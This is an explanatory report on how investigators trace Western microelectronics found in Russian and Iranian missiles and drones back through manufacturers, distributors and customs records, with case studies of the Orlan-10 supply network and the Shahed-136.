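# Tracing Western microelectronics into Russian and Iranian weapons through debris and customs data

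## What a recovered chip and a customs record can show

Component tracing means identifying the parts inside a recovered weapon and following them back through the companies that made, sold and shipped them. UN experts and others had already done this with drones from the war in Yemen, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave investigators a huge amount of new material. Ukrainian crews collect the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones across the country, and it contains many microelectronic parts with American, European and Asian brand names.

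Many of those brands belong to companies that may not legally sell to the Russian arms industry. The investigative group Conflict Armament Research (CAR) counts 39 countries in the Global Export Control Coalition (the "sanctions coalition") in its part of *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), a report written with the export-control specialist David Hayes. The coalition has coordinated its export controls on Russia since the invasion. So the parts either left before the controls took effect or were diverted, which means they passed from a lawful sale to a buyer or use that the rules forbid.

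The markings on a recovered chip identify the product and sometimes the production batch. Customs and trade data identify buyers, sellers or at least countries, but almost never the batch. Neither source is enough to trace a chip very far, and most of the investigator's skill lies in linking the two.

### From the designer to the circuit board

A microcontroller is a small processor that might run a washing machine or a drone's flight computer. The company that designs it and owns the brand, in Texas for example, often does not make it. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, might etch the circuits onto silicon wafers in Taiwan. A plant in Malaysia might then cut up the wafers, seal each chip in a plastic package and print the markings on top.

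The manufacturer then sells the finished chips by the reel to a distributor, which resells them, often to other resellers. An authorised distributor has a contract with the manufacturer. It sells to equipment makers and to smaller traders without such a contract, who sell to one another, to web shops and to anyone with a credit card. Eventually a factory solders the chip onto a circuit board, which goes into a missile's navigation unit.

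Records are good at the top of this chain. The designer knows which batches it shipped to which distributor, and the distributor has its invoices. In the EU, exporters of dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses) must keep invoices and the names of consignees for five years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. Further down, a small trader may not have kept its invoices and has little reason to answer outside inquiries. Each border crossing should produce a customs declaration, but a resale between two offices in Shenzhen produces none.

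Manufacturers are fairly open about the limits of their ability to track their products. CAR reports that in January 2025, an EU company whose signal relay had been found in a North Korean missile told investigators that the relay was used in many civil industries and sold through several distribution partners, and that the company could not trace onward sales, especially online. It also mass-produced the relay without serial numbers. Ordinary chips present the same problem because, unlike a car, a chip has no number of its own and shares all its surface markings with thousands of others.

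Parts from different manufacturers often pass through the same intermediaries, and traces across hundreds of supply chains have led to just a few large distributors. This evidence suggests that diversion typically happens at the distributor level or below.

### Reading the wreckage

Conflict Armament Research, the organisation behind that evidence, is based in Britain. It began work in 2011 and has worked alongside the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. It specialises in documenting debris by photographing recovered weapons and recording the markings on each part.

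To establish custody, CAR's teams go to the weapon, record the date and coordinates of the examination, and ask the forces holding it how they got it. Without this record, a loose chip proves nothing about any missile. The investigators then photograph the parts and enter each marking into a database, iTrace. Since February 2022 they have inspected hundreds of advanced weapons this way and documented well over 12,000 components. CAR does not build cases on pictures from social media, partly because their provenance is hard to check and partly because they seldom show the internal markings needed to trace a part.

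Investigators then send a trace request, formally asking the manufacturer or seller of a marked part to whom it sold the part. CAR says that between February 2022 and April 2025 it sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine.

Such a request can include the marks on a chip. Suppose a chip carries four, in this order: the logo of Halvern (a company invented for this example), `HV4820-I`, `2317` and `K7Q04`.

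If a chip is genuine, its logo identifies the company that designed it or owns the design. The logo does not show where the chip was made, because the company may have used an outside foundry, and it is not evidence that Halvern sold anything to a missile factory. Conflict Armament Research has found the marks of roughly 300 manufacturers, headquartered in at least 24 countries or territories. It has no evidence that any of them exported missile or drone parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia after the invasion, or that they knew of the military use before the sale.

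Anyone can look up the part number, `HV4820-I`, in Halvern's catalogue and learn that the chip is a microcontroller rated for industrial temperatures. An investigator can then work out its customs code and export-control class. The number does not identify the chip as a weapons part, since the same chip in a factory pump would carry the same number.

A chip's date code gives the year and often the week of manufacture. The code `2317` means the 17th week of 2023, the last full week of April. Four digits in this order are common, but some companies use letters or private ciphers that only they can decode. In April 2023, a Conflict Armament Research team examining a Shahed drone found a voltage converter whose mark showed that it was made between 9 and 15 January of that year.

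A date code gives the earliest date a chip could have gone into a weapon. No one could have installed the hypothetical chip before late April 2023, so it reached the weapon's maker more than a year after the coalition tightened its rules. An older date code does not show that a chip arrived before the rules tightened. A chip with the code `2117` might have entered Russia in 2021, or it might have sat in a Hong Kong warehouse for two years and entered in 2023. CAR is therefore right to say only that a component's production date makes its export before or after the controls probable, and for old chips that inference is fairly weak.

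`K7Q04` is the lot code, which ties the chip to a production batch. It means nothing to the public, but the maker finds it more useful than any other mark on the package. Halvern's sales records show that lot K7Q04 held 12,000 chips, of which 9,000 went to a distributor in Germany and 3,000 to one in Hong Kong. No mark on the chip shows which distributor received it. If a second wreck yields a Halvern chip from a lot that went only to Hong Kong, then Hong Kong becomes the more likely source of the first chip too. CAR works in roughly this way, comparing answers from many manufacturers until the same intermediary keeps appearing. If the distributor in Hong Kong replies and names three customers, the investigators write to them, but if it does not reply, the trace stops there.

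### Fakes, burnt parts and small samples

CAR has confirmed with brand owners that some of the chips are counterfeit. Counterfeiters commonly grind the markings off a used or cheaper chip and print those of a more valuable one. A lot code that the brand owner never issued, or issued for a different product, is a strong sign of this. If a chip is fake, the brand owner did not supply it and has no sale to look up, so investigators can usually trace it little further.

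Fire and impact destroy other markings, and small, cheap parts often have no room for a full marking. In 20 Shahed-136-type drones, CAR's teams documented nearly 2,000 components and could identify the brand of just over 1,400. The remaining parts may or may not resemble the identified ones.

Field teams see only some of the weapons the Ukrainians recover, and Conflict Armament Research (CAR) warns that its data are neither a full parts list for any missile nor a baseline for the whole war. By April 2025 it had examined 18 Kh-101 cruise missiles, three Kh-69s and a single Oreshnik, Russia's new intermediate-range ballistic missile. Percentages from such small samples can change a lot as more weapons are examined. In February 2024 CAR linked 75% of the electronic parts in one North Korean missile to companies incorporated in the United States. By April 2025 the American-owned share for the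 North Korean missiles in its data was 48%. The later figure is preferable because it comes from a larger sample, though the criteria may also differ slightly.

It is also worth remembering that a percentage of components gives a one-cent capacitor the same weight as the processor that steers the missile.

### Ukraine's public database

The War & Sanctions portal exists to publish its findings, whereas CAR traces components privately. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, opened the portal's components database with just over 2,000 entries, and military intelligence now maintains it. Soldiers capture the weapons, and the State Research Institute of Forensic Expertise and other Ukrainian laboratories identify the parts, according to the NACP. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, describes entries with rotatable 3D models of the weapons, the manufacturer of each part, and links to companies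 involved in procurement.

On 2 March 2026 the portal's counter showed 5,534 components from 190 weapons, according to DroneXL. In August the total was 5,816 from 202, according to LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026). The latest count, dated 13 November 2026 on War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, is 6,377 components from 214 weapons. The database grew by 282 entries in the five months to August and by 561 in the next three months. This growth depends on how fast Ukrainian laboratories identify parts and how fast the directorate publishes them, so the increase is not evidence that Russian imports doubled. Because the portal lists only foreign components, readers cannot use it to calculate what share of a Russian missile is foreign.

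The portal sorts its entries by "manufacturer's headquarters country", which is easily confused with the country where a part was made. DroneXL writes that the portal gives the country of origin, and Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026), about the Kometa satellite-navigation system, presents what is most likely a count of American brands as a count of parts made in the United States.

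Even a manufacturer's headquarters can be hard to assign to one country. The portal's menu of manufacturers lists Adesto Technologies, an American memory-chip company, and notes in brackets that it belongs to Dialog Semiconductor and through it to Renesas. Dialog was British and Renesas is Japanese, so the same chip could be counted as American, British or Japanese depending on when someone filled in the field. Baikal Electronics, a Russian designer, also appears among the foreign producers, presumably because a foundry in Taiwan made its processors. Another entry is "Electrostatic sensitive device", a standard handling warning on electronics that somebody seems to have copied into the wrong box. These problems do little harm to the database as a catalogue of what was in the wreckage, but they are a reason to look at the photograph before quoting the total.

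### Two kinds of trade data

Investigators turn to trade data when manufacturers can't tell them any more. Both kinds of trade data rely on the HS code, an internationally shared six-digit number that customs services use to classify a type of good. In 8542.31, 85 stands for electrical machinery, 8542 for integrated circuits, and the final 31 for processors and controllers. Halvern's microcontroller falls under this code, as does every other processor from the very cheap to the very powerful.

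A transaction-level customs record is one customs declaration. Partner-reported statistics are trade totals published by the countries that sell to Russia, and researchers lean on them because Russia stopped publishing its own detailed figures in 2022. Here is an invented entry of each kind:

| Field | Transaction-level customs record | Partner-reported statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 July 2023 | Year 2023 |
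| Importer | Firm P, St Petersburg, with tax number | – |
| Seller | Firm Q, Hong Kong | – |
| Countries | Made in Malaysia, dispatched from China | Country A's exports to Russia |
| HS code | 8542.31 | 8542.31 |
| Description | "Microcontroller HV4820-I for industrial automation" | – |
| Brand | Halvern | – |
| Quantity | 3,000 pieces | 2.1 tonnes |
| Value | $27,000 | $14 million |

A customs declaration contains more information than a recovered chip. It can come from a customs service, a leak, or a commercial provider that sells trade records by subscription. Kharon, one such provider, uses shipping records to show that Chip Space Electronics exported electronic components of EU origin between June and December 2023, before any government had sanctioned the firm.

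Investigators usually link debris to customs declarations through a company name. CAR's teams found the same satellite-navigation unit, the SN-99, in several Russian missiles and identified its producer as KB Navis. They could then look up the firm in commercially available trade records. These had no entry for the particular chips the teams had examined, but they showed that KB Navis's European purchases stopped right after February 2022 while its trade with a company in China grew.

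A customs record is strong evidence about a buyer but weaker evidence about a particular part, because a declaration does not normally include the lot code. If the Halvern chip in the wreck shares a part number with the 3,000 Halvern chips in the customs data, that shipment is only a possible source. The importer may be a trading house that supplies both dishwasher and drone factories, and it chooses how to describe the goods. The seller may be little more than a registered name, since a Hong Kong company needs neither a physical office there nor a resident owner. Goods carried across the border in a suitcase do not appear in the records. A leaked or resold dataset may also contain only a fraction of all declarations, and the dataset's buyer often cannot check how large that fraction is.

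Partner-reported statistics are official, public and fairly complete for the countries that publish them, so they suit questions about totals and trends. But they don't include company or brand names, and they list goods under the declared destination. This hides the real destination of transshipped goods, which are sent through a third country, often under new documents. If a German exporter declares a shipment for Kazakhstan and the chips travel on to Moscow, Germany's figures show an export to Kazakhstan.

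Two research institutes have done much of the work with these data. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has traced particular importers by combining customs records with evidence from dismantled weapons. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, works mostly with trade data and estimates how much of Russia's supply gets through.

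### The rules that a sale may break

Whether a sale was illegal depends on the date, the good and the jurisdiction, and quite often it was legal. Manufacturers and governments have frequently told CAR that a component was not under export control when it was sold.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS explains that whether an item needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. Sensitive goods have a five-character classification number on the Commerce Control List. Everything else under the department's jurisdiction is classed as EAR99, which the International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* describes as generally "low-technology consumer goods". EAR99 goods usually need no licence unless they are bound for an embargoed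 country, a buyer of concern or a forbidden use. Some of the American electronics that CAR has recovered from missiles are EAR99, so the description is not a reliable guide to what the goods can do.

BIS now requires a licence to export any item on the Commerce Control List to Russia, and it also requires one for many EAR99 goods, which it lists by HS code, as ArentFox Schiff's *What You Need to Know about the New Russia/Belarus Sanctions, Export Controls* sets out. One of those lists, Supplement 7, also applies to Iran. A great deal of diversion relies on the difference in rules between destinations. An American distributor can often send an EAR99 chip to a buyer in Hong Kong without a licence, provided it has no reason to suspect the buyer, but would need one to send the same chip to Moscow.

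American rules also cover American-made items wherever they are, and foreign-made items with more than a minimal amount of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule can cover even an item with no American parts, if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. Since most of the world's chip factories use American equipment or design software, the version of the rule for Russia and Belarus covers a large share of the chips on the market. A trader in Shenzhen who ships a Taiwanese-made processor to Russia may therefore be breaking American law, though enforcing that law against the trader is a separate problem.

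The EU has two provisions called catch-all clauses. The older one, in the 2021 dual-use regulation, extends licensing to unlisted goods if they are for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military items that left the EU without authorisation. CAR considers it too narrow for ordinary components because it depends on the end user's location and does little to control goods whose stated use changes after the sale.

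The newer clause dates from July 2025 and applies to advanced technology that the EU already bans for Russia, including integrated circuits. Skadden's *EU Targets Russia’s Energy, Financial and Defense Sectors in 18th Sanctions Package* (2025) explains that once a national authority informs an exporter that a shipment to a third country may be meant for a Russian user, the exporter needs a licence for it. Finland's Foreign Ministry's *EU adopts extensive 18th sanctions package* gives the test as reason to suspect circumvention. A government can therefore intervene even when the paperwork shows nothing wrong, but it needs grounds for suspicion, and debris and trade records are two of the few possible sources.

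To help companies decide which orders to treat with suspicion, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List, which has 50 HS codes covering the goods they consider most useful to Russian weapons production. The tiers below follow BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024).

| Tier | Codes | Reason for inclusion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
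| 1 | 4 | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia does not make them and few others do | Processors, memories, amplifiers |
| 2 | 5 | Russia may make some but prefers coalition products | Radio navigation equipment, ceramic capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Further electronics with a wider range of suppliers | Transistors, antennas, cameras |
| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and other parts | Ball bearings, optical sights |
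| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Oscilloscopes, wafer-making machines |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Lathes, milling machines |

The list is a warning to industry, and the licensing duties come from the regulations behind it. It deliberately includes both EAR99 goods and closely controlled ones, because the authorities built it partly from parts found on the battlefield. Fewer than a tenth of the parts in CAR's sample fall outside it. Because the list uses customs codes, its categories are broad. A shipment under 8542.31 is in the top tier whether it holds guidance processors or controllers for electric toothbrushes, and the exporter still has to find out who is buying.

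## The Orlan-10 drone: from captured parts to an importer in St Petersburg

In August 2022, RUSI published *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, 2022), an inventory of the foreign electronics inside 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, from cruise missiles to field radios. RUSI counted at least 450 types of foreign component. American companies appeared to have made 317 of them, according to the RUSI findings quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

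The researchers worked mainly from technical assessments of weapons that Ukrainian forces had recovered and taken apart. They combined the assessments in one database, standardised the entries and compared component markings with manufacturers' published product descriptions and serial numbers. RUSI staff also examined a sample of the weapons in Ukraine to check the data. The total counts types of component, so a microcontroller found in ten systems counts once.

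Byrne and colleagues took the inventory as evidence that Russia depends on foreign parts. This inference is well supported, because a Russian company must show the defence ministry that no domestic alternative exists before it puts a foreign component into military equipment. Each part on the list is therefore probably one that Russian industry could not replace when it designed the weapon.

The inventory is weaker evidence of smuggling. MacAskill (2022), in *Exclusive-Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts*, reported that many of the parts cost only a few dollars and that Russian companies could have bought them online before the invasion. But at least 80 of the types had been under US export controls since 2014 or earlier, and RUSI concluded that the Russian arms industry had evaded those controls. It probably had, but a parts list cannot rule out that a particular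 chip was exported under a licence or before the controls applied, and some of the weapons may date from the end of the Soviet era.

Some parts were also hard to identify because they carried too little information, and a few part numbers no longer appeared in any manufacturer's or reseller's catalogue. The team could not rule out counterfeits, but it assumed that most parts were genuine, partly because its members had seen internal Russian government assessments that described a critical dependence on certain foreign manufacturers. X-raying the parts could have tested this assumption, but the war made that difficult.

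The first version of *Silicon Lifeline* placed Gumstix, a Californian maker of small computer boards, in Germany, but RUSI corrected this the same day. B4Ukraine's *To cut Russia's silicon lifeline, foreign tech companies must face stronger bans* wrongly described the 317 American-brand types as made in the United States.

Reuters, which worked with RUSI on the investigation, used Russian customs records to check whether the supply had stopped. It found more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components that reached Russia between the invasion and the end of May 2022. Only one of the three commercial providers that sold Reuters the records had data for 2022, so the reporters compared a sample of its older entries with the other two providers' records and found that they matched.

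The count of 15,000 shipments doesn't show how many chips went into weapons. Texas Instruments said that 36 of its shipments in the data were already on their way when the war began, and Intel said that some of its deliveries went to its own offices in Russia. Third-party sellers sent most of the rest, but a shipment can hold three chips or thirty thousand, and the buyer may have had nothing to do with weapons. Reuters could not establish how any specific chip in a recovered weapon had got there. To trace the chips more closely, the investigators had to pick one weapon and find out who bought parts for its factory.

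### The importer behind the drone maker

RUSI, Reuters and the Russian investigative outlet iStories investigated the Orlan-10, a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone that costs roughly $87,000 to $120,000 per system, and published the results in December 2022. *The Orlan Complex* (Byrne, Watling and colleagues, 2022) presents RUSI's part of the work, and *Exclusive-The global supply trail that leads to Russia’s killer drones* (Grey, Tamman and Zholobova, 2022) presents the reporters' part.

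The drone is mainly used to find targets for artillery. RUSI's fieldwork in Ukraine suggests that Russian artillery can respond within three minutes of detecting a target when an Orlan-10 is overhead, compared with about 20 minutes without one. The drone's foreign parts include a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics in the flight controls, a satellite-navigation module from u-blox and a model-aircraft engine from the Japanese company Saito.

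The Special Technology Centre (STC) in St Petersburg designs and builds the Orlan-10. In December 2016 the United States sanctioned STC for helping Russian military intelligence interfere in that year's presidential election. From then on, Americans could not legally supply the company, even through a middleman.

Byrne and colleagues found from customs data that STC did not appear to import any foreign components directly. But the captured drones contained foreign components, so another company had to be importing them. Someone who had only the customs data might have concluded that STC built its drones from Russian parts.

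According to Grey and colleagues, a Russian official provided financial records showing that STC had paid tens of millions of dollars to its most notable supplier, a little-known St Petersburg company called SMT-iLogic. Customs records showed that SMT-iLogic had imported about $70 million of mostly electronic goods since 2017. Nearly 80% of its income came from STC, according to a record of its receipts and payments seen by the reporters.

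According to the same documents, Russia's defence ministry, STC's biggest customer, paid the company nearly 6 billion roubles (about $99 million) between February and August 2022.

Together, the customs and bank records show that SMT-iLogic, an electronics importer, got most of its income from a drone maker with no visible imports. Neither kind of record would have been enough alone, because in customs data SMT-iLogic is one of many Russian firms that buy foreign chips, and a bank transfer to it could be payment for almost anything. Some uncertainty remains, since about a fifth of the importer's income came from elsewhere and a transfer doesn't list the parts it paid for. Outsiders also cannot inspect the bank records.

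Company filings are easier for others to check. SMT-iLogic dates from November 2015, and its filings from 2017 list Aleksei Terentiev and Oleg Tsarik among the founders and shareholders. Both men also hold shares in STC and are named on dozens of its patents, several of which explicitly mention technology for the Orlan-10. In August 2017 they and several other STC shareholders disappeared from SMT-iLogic's official records, so anyone who checked only the current entry would have missed the connection.

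When Reuters asked Terentiev about SMT-iLogic, he said he did not know the company. When reminded that he was listed as a founder, he said he remembered something but had lost connection with it. STC's chief executive said he knew nothing about it.

One shareholder from the founders' time, Aleksandr Shepilov, stayed. He is named on at least 45 patents, many of them filed by STC and a military signals academy in St Petersburg. One of these, granted in July 2018, covers a way of locating radio transmitters that the inventors tested with an Orlan-10. Byrne and colleagues infer that Shepilov went on helping STC while he owned part of the importer. But patents are granted some time after the work is done, so this one is better evidence of a long association with STC than of what he was doing in 2018.

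Grey and colleagues write that the importer, SMT-iLogic, has the same office address as STC. *The Orlan Complex* reports more specifically that SMT-iLogic has a unit in the same building as a former STC subsidiary, now liquidated, in which STC held 76%. The building also houses a training centre for drone operators, whose director used to run that subsidiary. Unrelated companies often share office buildings, so the address would be weak evidence without the founders and the payments.

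The bank records showed that STC was paying SMT-iLogic large sums, and the filings made it unlikely that SMT-iLogic was just an independent wholesaler with one large customer. RUSI concluded that the importer was "likely" buying on STC's behalf, and that STC could use it as a deniable front because no government had yet sanctioned it. That wording seems to fit the evidence.

### The Gumstix modules

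Once the investigators had the importer's name, they could go back to the trade data to find its suppliers. One was IK Tech, a Florida company owned by Igor Kazhdan, a dual Russian-US citizen. Between 2018 and 2021 IK Tech sold about $2.2 million of electronics to Russia, more than 90% of it to SMT-iLogic.

This trade included the Gumstix GUM3703FEBY, a computer-on-module, which is a complete small computer on a single board that an engineer can build into a larger device. Byrne and colleagues found that between October 2020 and February 2022 IK Tech sent more than 1,300 of these modules to SMT-iLogic and to Device Consulting, another St Petersburg company. The bank records showed that STC had paid Device Consulting millions of dollars as well. During its work for *Silicon Lifeline*, RUSI had already found the same model, which was under US export control, in the payload control unit of an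 Orlan-10.

Grey and colleagues give a smaller figure, about 1,000 boards worth some $274,000, because they count only sales to SMT-iLogic and stop in October 2021. They are also more cautious about the match. Photographs of one captured drone showed a board "almost identical" to those IK Tech had shipped, and a parts list from another drone placed the board in the control unit.

The evidence connects a captured drone to a model number, the model number to IK Tech's shipments, the shipments to two importers, and the importers to STC through the bank records. Documents about particular companies support the connections from the shipments onward, but only the model number connects the drone to the shipments, and all 1,300 modules share that number with every other GUM3703FEBY that Gumstix ever sold.

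So the module in the captured drone may not have come from Florida. STC could have bought it before October 2020, since investigators were already finding u-blox navigation modules in Orlan-10s in 2018. It could also have come from another seller, such as Asia Pacific Links, a Hong Kong company that supplied Gumstix computer modules to the same Russian network in 2022. Some of IK Tech's modules may also have gone into a different STC product or to one of the importers' other customers.

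The match shows that the route could supply parts for the drone. By early 2022 it had delivered the right part, in quantities suited to series production, to two companies that the drone's maker was paying. If each drone needs one module, IK Tech's deliveries were enough for about 1,300 drones.

The match is also stronger evidence than most because the part is unusual. The modules cost around $270 each, and presumably few Russian companies buy them by the hundred. A common Texas Instruments amplifier would have matched a large share of Russia's electronics importers.

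To trace a module to a particular sale, investigators would need both an identifying number from the wreck and Gumstix's sales records. Conflict Armament Research later took this approach with parts of a North Korean missile. Gumstix told Reuters that it was "very concerned", had no customers in Russia and would investigate.

### What the courts added

US federal agents had arrested Kazhdan two weeks before the invasion. He had used the name "Alex Stanton" to run IK Tech and a second company, GeoSat Microwave. Until some time in 2022, Device Consulting's website carried a letter signed by Alex Stanton certifying the St Petersburg firm as an authorised distributor of GeoSat products.

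Prosecutors charged Kazhdan with 13 counts of smuggling and evading export controls between December 2021 and February 2022. The case concerned power amplifiers from the American company Qorvo, which engineers often use in radar and communications equipment, not the Gumstix boards. Prosecutors alleged that in December 2021 he obtained 60 amplifiers of one model and 40 of another and sent them to Device Consulting without the required licence. Ukrainian officials have found Qorvo amplifiers in the radio circuits of Orlan drones, and RUSI describes those from a captured Orlan-10 as very similar to the ones Kazhdan's company exported.

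Qorvo (2023) replied that it had never done business with Kazhdan and that its products had left the country without its knowledge. The company told Reuters that the declared destination of the parts was a distributor in Florida. If so, Qorvo would have recorded an ordinary domestic sale, and an export check would not have flagged it.

Kazhdan pleaded guilty to two charges. Grey and colleagues report that in November 2022 he was sentenced to three years' probation, a $200 fine and the forfeiture of about $7,000, around 0.3% of IK Tech's sales to Russia. He could have faced 40 years in prison if convicted on all counts. He told the court that he had met the Russian importers at a satellite conference in 2016 and that they soon persuaded him to skirt the reporting and licensing rules.

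His guilty plea filled a gap in the customs declarations, which show that goods crossed a border but not whether the seller had a licence or knew that one was necessary. According to Grey and colleagues, it is unclear from the court documents whether the American authorities knew where the amplifiers would end up. The conviction therefore proves illegal exports to Russia, but the connection to the drone factory still depends on the bank and company records.

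The connection to the drone was more direct in a German case. The Generalbundesanwalt, Germany's federal prosecutor, had Waldemar W., the founder of two electronics trading companies in the Saarland, placed in pre-trial detention. The prosecutor suspected him of supplying components commonly used in the Orlan-10 to a Russian company that makes the drone and other military hardware.

In July 2024 a court in Stuttgart sentenced a 59-year-old trader who fits this description to six years and nine months in prison and ordered the confiscation of about €880,000, according to ABC News' *A German court convicts a businessman of delivering components with military use*. RFE/RL's *German Court Convicts Russian-German Couple Of Supplying Electronics For Drones* reports that the trade involved about 120,000 parts in 54 deliveries. Duane Morris' *Germany* describes how some of the paperwork went through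 Hong Kong and Turkey, and how false documents named customers in Germany as the buyers of some of the goods.

According to RUSI's trade data, the German supplier Industrial Components Weirich shipped almost exclusively to SMT-iLogic and Device Consulting. Published accounts of the German case do not name the trader's companies, so it is unconfirmed whether Weirich was one of them.

### New suppliers after the invasion

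The importers' purchases rose sharply after February 2022, and Hong Kong companies became SMT-iLogic's main source. The largest of them, Asia Pacific Links, supplied a quarter of SMT-iLogic's imports in 2022. Anton Trofimov, a Russian who lives in Toronto, founded the company in 2014. A Reuters journalist who visited its Hong Kong office found nobody there, and the receptionist said it shared a partitioned room with three other tenants.

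Asia Pacific Links exported about $5.2 million of parts between March and September 2022, up from $2.3 million in the same months of 2021, according to Grey and colleagues. Its deliveries to SMT-iLogic in that period included $1.8 million of chips from Analog Devices, $641,000 from Texas Instruments and $238,000 from Xilinx. RUSI's figure for the company's post-invasion shipments is over $9 million, but it includes Device Consulting. Because these figures are in dollars, some of the increase may reflect higher prices.

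Some of the cargo closely matched the drone's parts. Between June and August 2022, Asia Pacific Links sent SMT-iLogic at least 800 export-controlled cellular modules of a kind often used in the Orlan-10, and other shipments that year contained u-blox navigation modules. The records also list Saito engines, which appear in photographs of recovered drones. Saito said it had not known about the shipments.

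The move to Hong Kong built partly on existing trade. Asia Pacific Links had already sold more than $10 million of components to Russian companies between 2019 and 2021, over half of it to SMT-iLogic and Device Consulting. Xinghua, which became SMT-iLogic's third-largest supplier with 11% of its imports, made its first delivery in December 2021, two months before the invasion. Xinghua mostly sent rugged portable computers made by the Taiwanese company Getac. Its owner also controls Luchengtech, a Beijing supplier to China's defence industry, which sold the two importers more than 200 model-aircraft engines in the summer of 2022.

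The United States sanctioned SMT-iLogic in May 2023, five months after the investigation came out, and the EU followed in February 2024. In September 2023 the US Commerce Department put SMT-iLogic, Device Consulting, Asia Pacific Links, Industrial Components Weirich and three Finnish companies on its Entity List, which names parties that need a special licence to receive American goods. The notice in the Federal Register (2023) cites a conspiracy to violate US export controls, including a scheme to supply STC with drone components for Russian military intelligence.

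That is official support for the investigators' account, though it is weaker than a court's finding. The government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is involved in such activity, and it did not set out its evidence in the notice. Officials may well have read the same public reporting.

Kiyan and Bacic (2025) followed the importer's later trade for Kharon in *How Western Tech Entered Russia’s Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion*, where they spell its name SMT-Aylogik. They found that it lost all but one of its direct German partners after the invasion and replaced them with companies across Asia. The table combines their findings with those of Grey and colleagues.

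| Supplier | Base | Recorded trade | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| IK Tech | Florida | $2.2 million to Russia, 2018–2021 | Owner convicted, 2022 |
| Asia Pacific Links | Hong Kong | $5.2 million, March–September 2022 | US Entity List, September 2023 |
| New Idea Guangzhou Technology | China | Over 1,900 shipments, February 2022–August 2023 | US Treasury sanctions |
| Margiana | Turkey | Over 750 shipments, August 2022–December 2023 | US Treasury sanctions, September 2023 |
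| Futrevo | India | Over $1.4 million of Common High Priority List goods, from November 2022 | US State Department sanctions, 2024 |

Margiana's recorded shipments continued for about three months after the Treasury sanctioned it. The sanctions on SMT-iLogic itself seem to have had more effect. Its trade volume fell after May 2023, according to Kiyan and Bacic, and it came to rely on a smaller group of Asian partners. It still obtained components from major Western brands, notably through Futrevo.

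It is hard to say how this affected the drone. RUSI had argued in 2022 that cutting the network would cause real delays, because Russian practice requires about three months of testing and certification for each new component in a design. A fall in one importer's trade could mean that STC was short of parts, or that it had found another importer not yet known outside Russia. STC was still in business in September 2024, when Vladimir Putin viewed a display of Orlan-10s there. More recent records of STC's outgoing payments could show whether it had changed importers, but the transfers Reuters described end in August 2022.

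## The Shahed-136 and Geran-2: one drone, two countries and changing suppliers

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone that flies to a fixed target up to about 2,000 kilometres away and explodes on impact. Russia began firing Iranian-made Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022 and later built its own version, the Geran-2. An Orlan-10 can return and fly again, but every Shahed needs a new set of electronics. Russia launched about 34,000 Geran-2s in 2025, according to Ukrainian air force figures in *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv*, an article by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). At that rate, the factories need more than 90 new sets of electronics a day.

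NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, analysed two Shaheds that came down in Odesa and Cherkasy in 2022. IPHR's *Terror in the Details*, which NAKO helped to write, names 16 companies from the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland whose parts have turned up in the drone. One of them, the antenna maker Tallysman, confirmed that the parts were its own and said they were typical of a consumer satnav.

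CAR's teams documented a larger sample, 20 drones, between 2022 and 2024. CAR and Hayes report that all but 15 of the roughly 1,400 parts with an identifiable brand, or about 99%, came from companies outside Russia and Iran. Those companies were headquartered in 13 countries. Even if all of the unidentified parts, up to 600, were Russian or Iranian, foreign parts would still make up 69% of the sample. Russian missiles contain a much larger share of domestic parts.

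Some of the 20 drones were built in Iran and others in Russia, so the total does not show which country relied more on imports. For Iranian drones alone, CAR found that 48% of the components carried the marks of American-owned companies.

### From a chip factory to a published finding

On 22 April 2023, Ukrainian forces recovered an Iranian-made Shahed in eastern Ukraine. Its air-data unit contained a voltage converter dated January, from a company based in China. Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) gives enough dates to measure how long each stage of the drone's life cycle lasted.

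| Event | Date in 2023 | Days since manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company makes the converter | 9–15 January | 0 |
| Ukrainian forces recover the drone | 22 April | 97–103 |
| CAR documents the drone | 2 May | 107–113 |
| CAR publishes the finding | 14 June | 150–156 |

In the first 14 weeks, the converter was sold, shipped to Iran and built into a drone, which was then sent to Russia and flown. CAR's own work, from recovery to publication, took less than eight weeks. Anyone who wanted to act on the finding was by then about five months behind the sale, and the finding provided only a date. CAR withheld the converter's unique markings because it was still using them for tracing, and how long a trace takes depends on how quickly the companies reply.

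The converter is also a single part, which CAR presumably chose because it was so new. Older chips in the same drone may have spent years in storage. The converter shows how fast the supply chain could move in early 2023, but not how fast it usually moved. Since it was a common Chinese product, it may never have passed through a company in the sanctions coalition.

A Japanese component took much longer to reach Ukraine. CAR found it in the wreckage of another Shahed-136 in 2023 and sent the manufacturer a trace request. The manufacturer confirmed that it was the same model as a part in delta-winged drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which investigates arms supplies to the Houthi movement, had recorded the earlier part.

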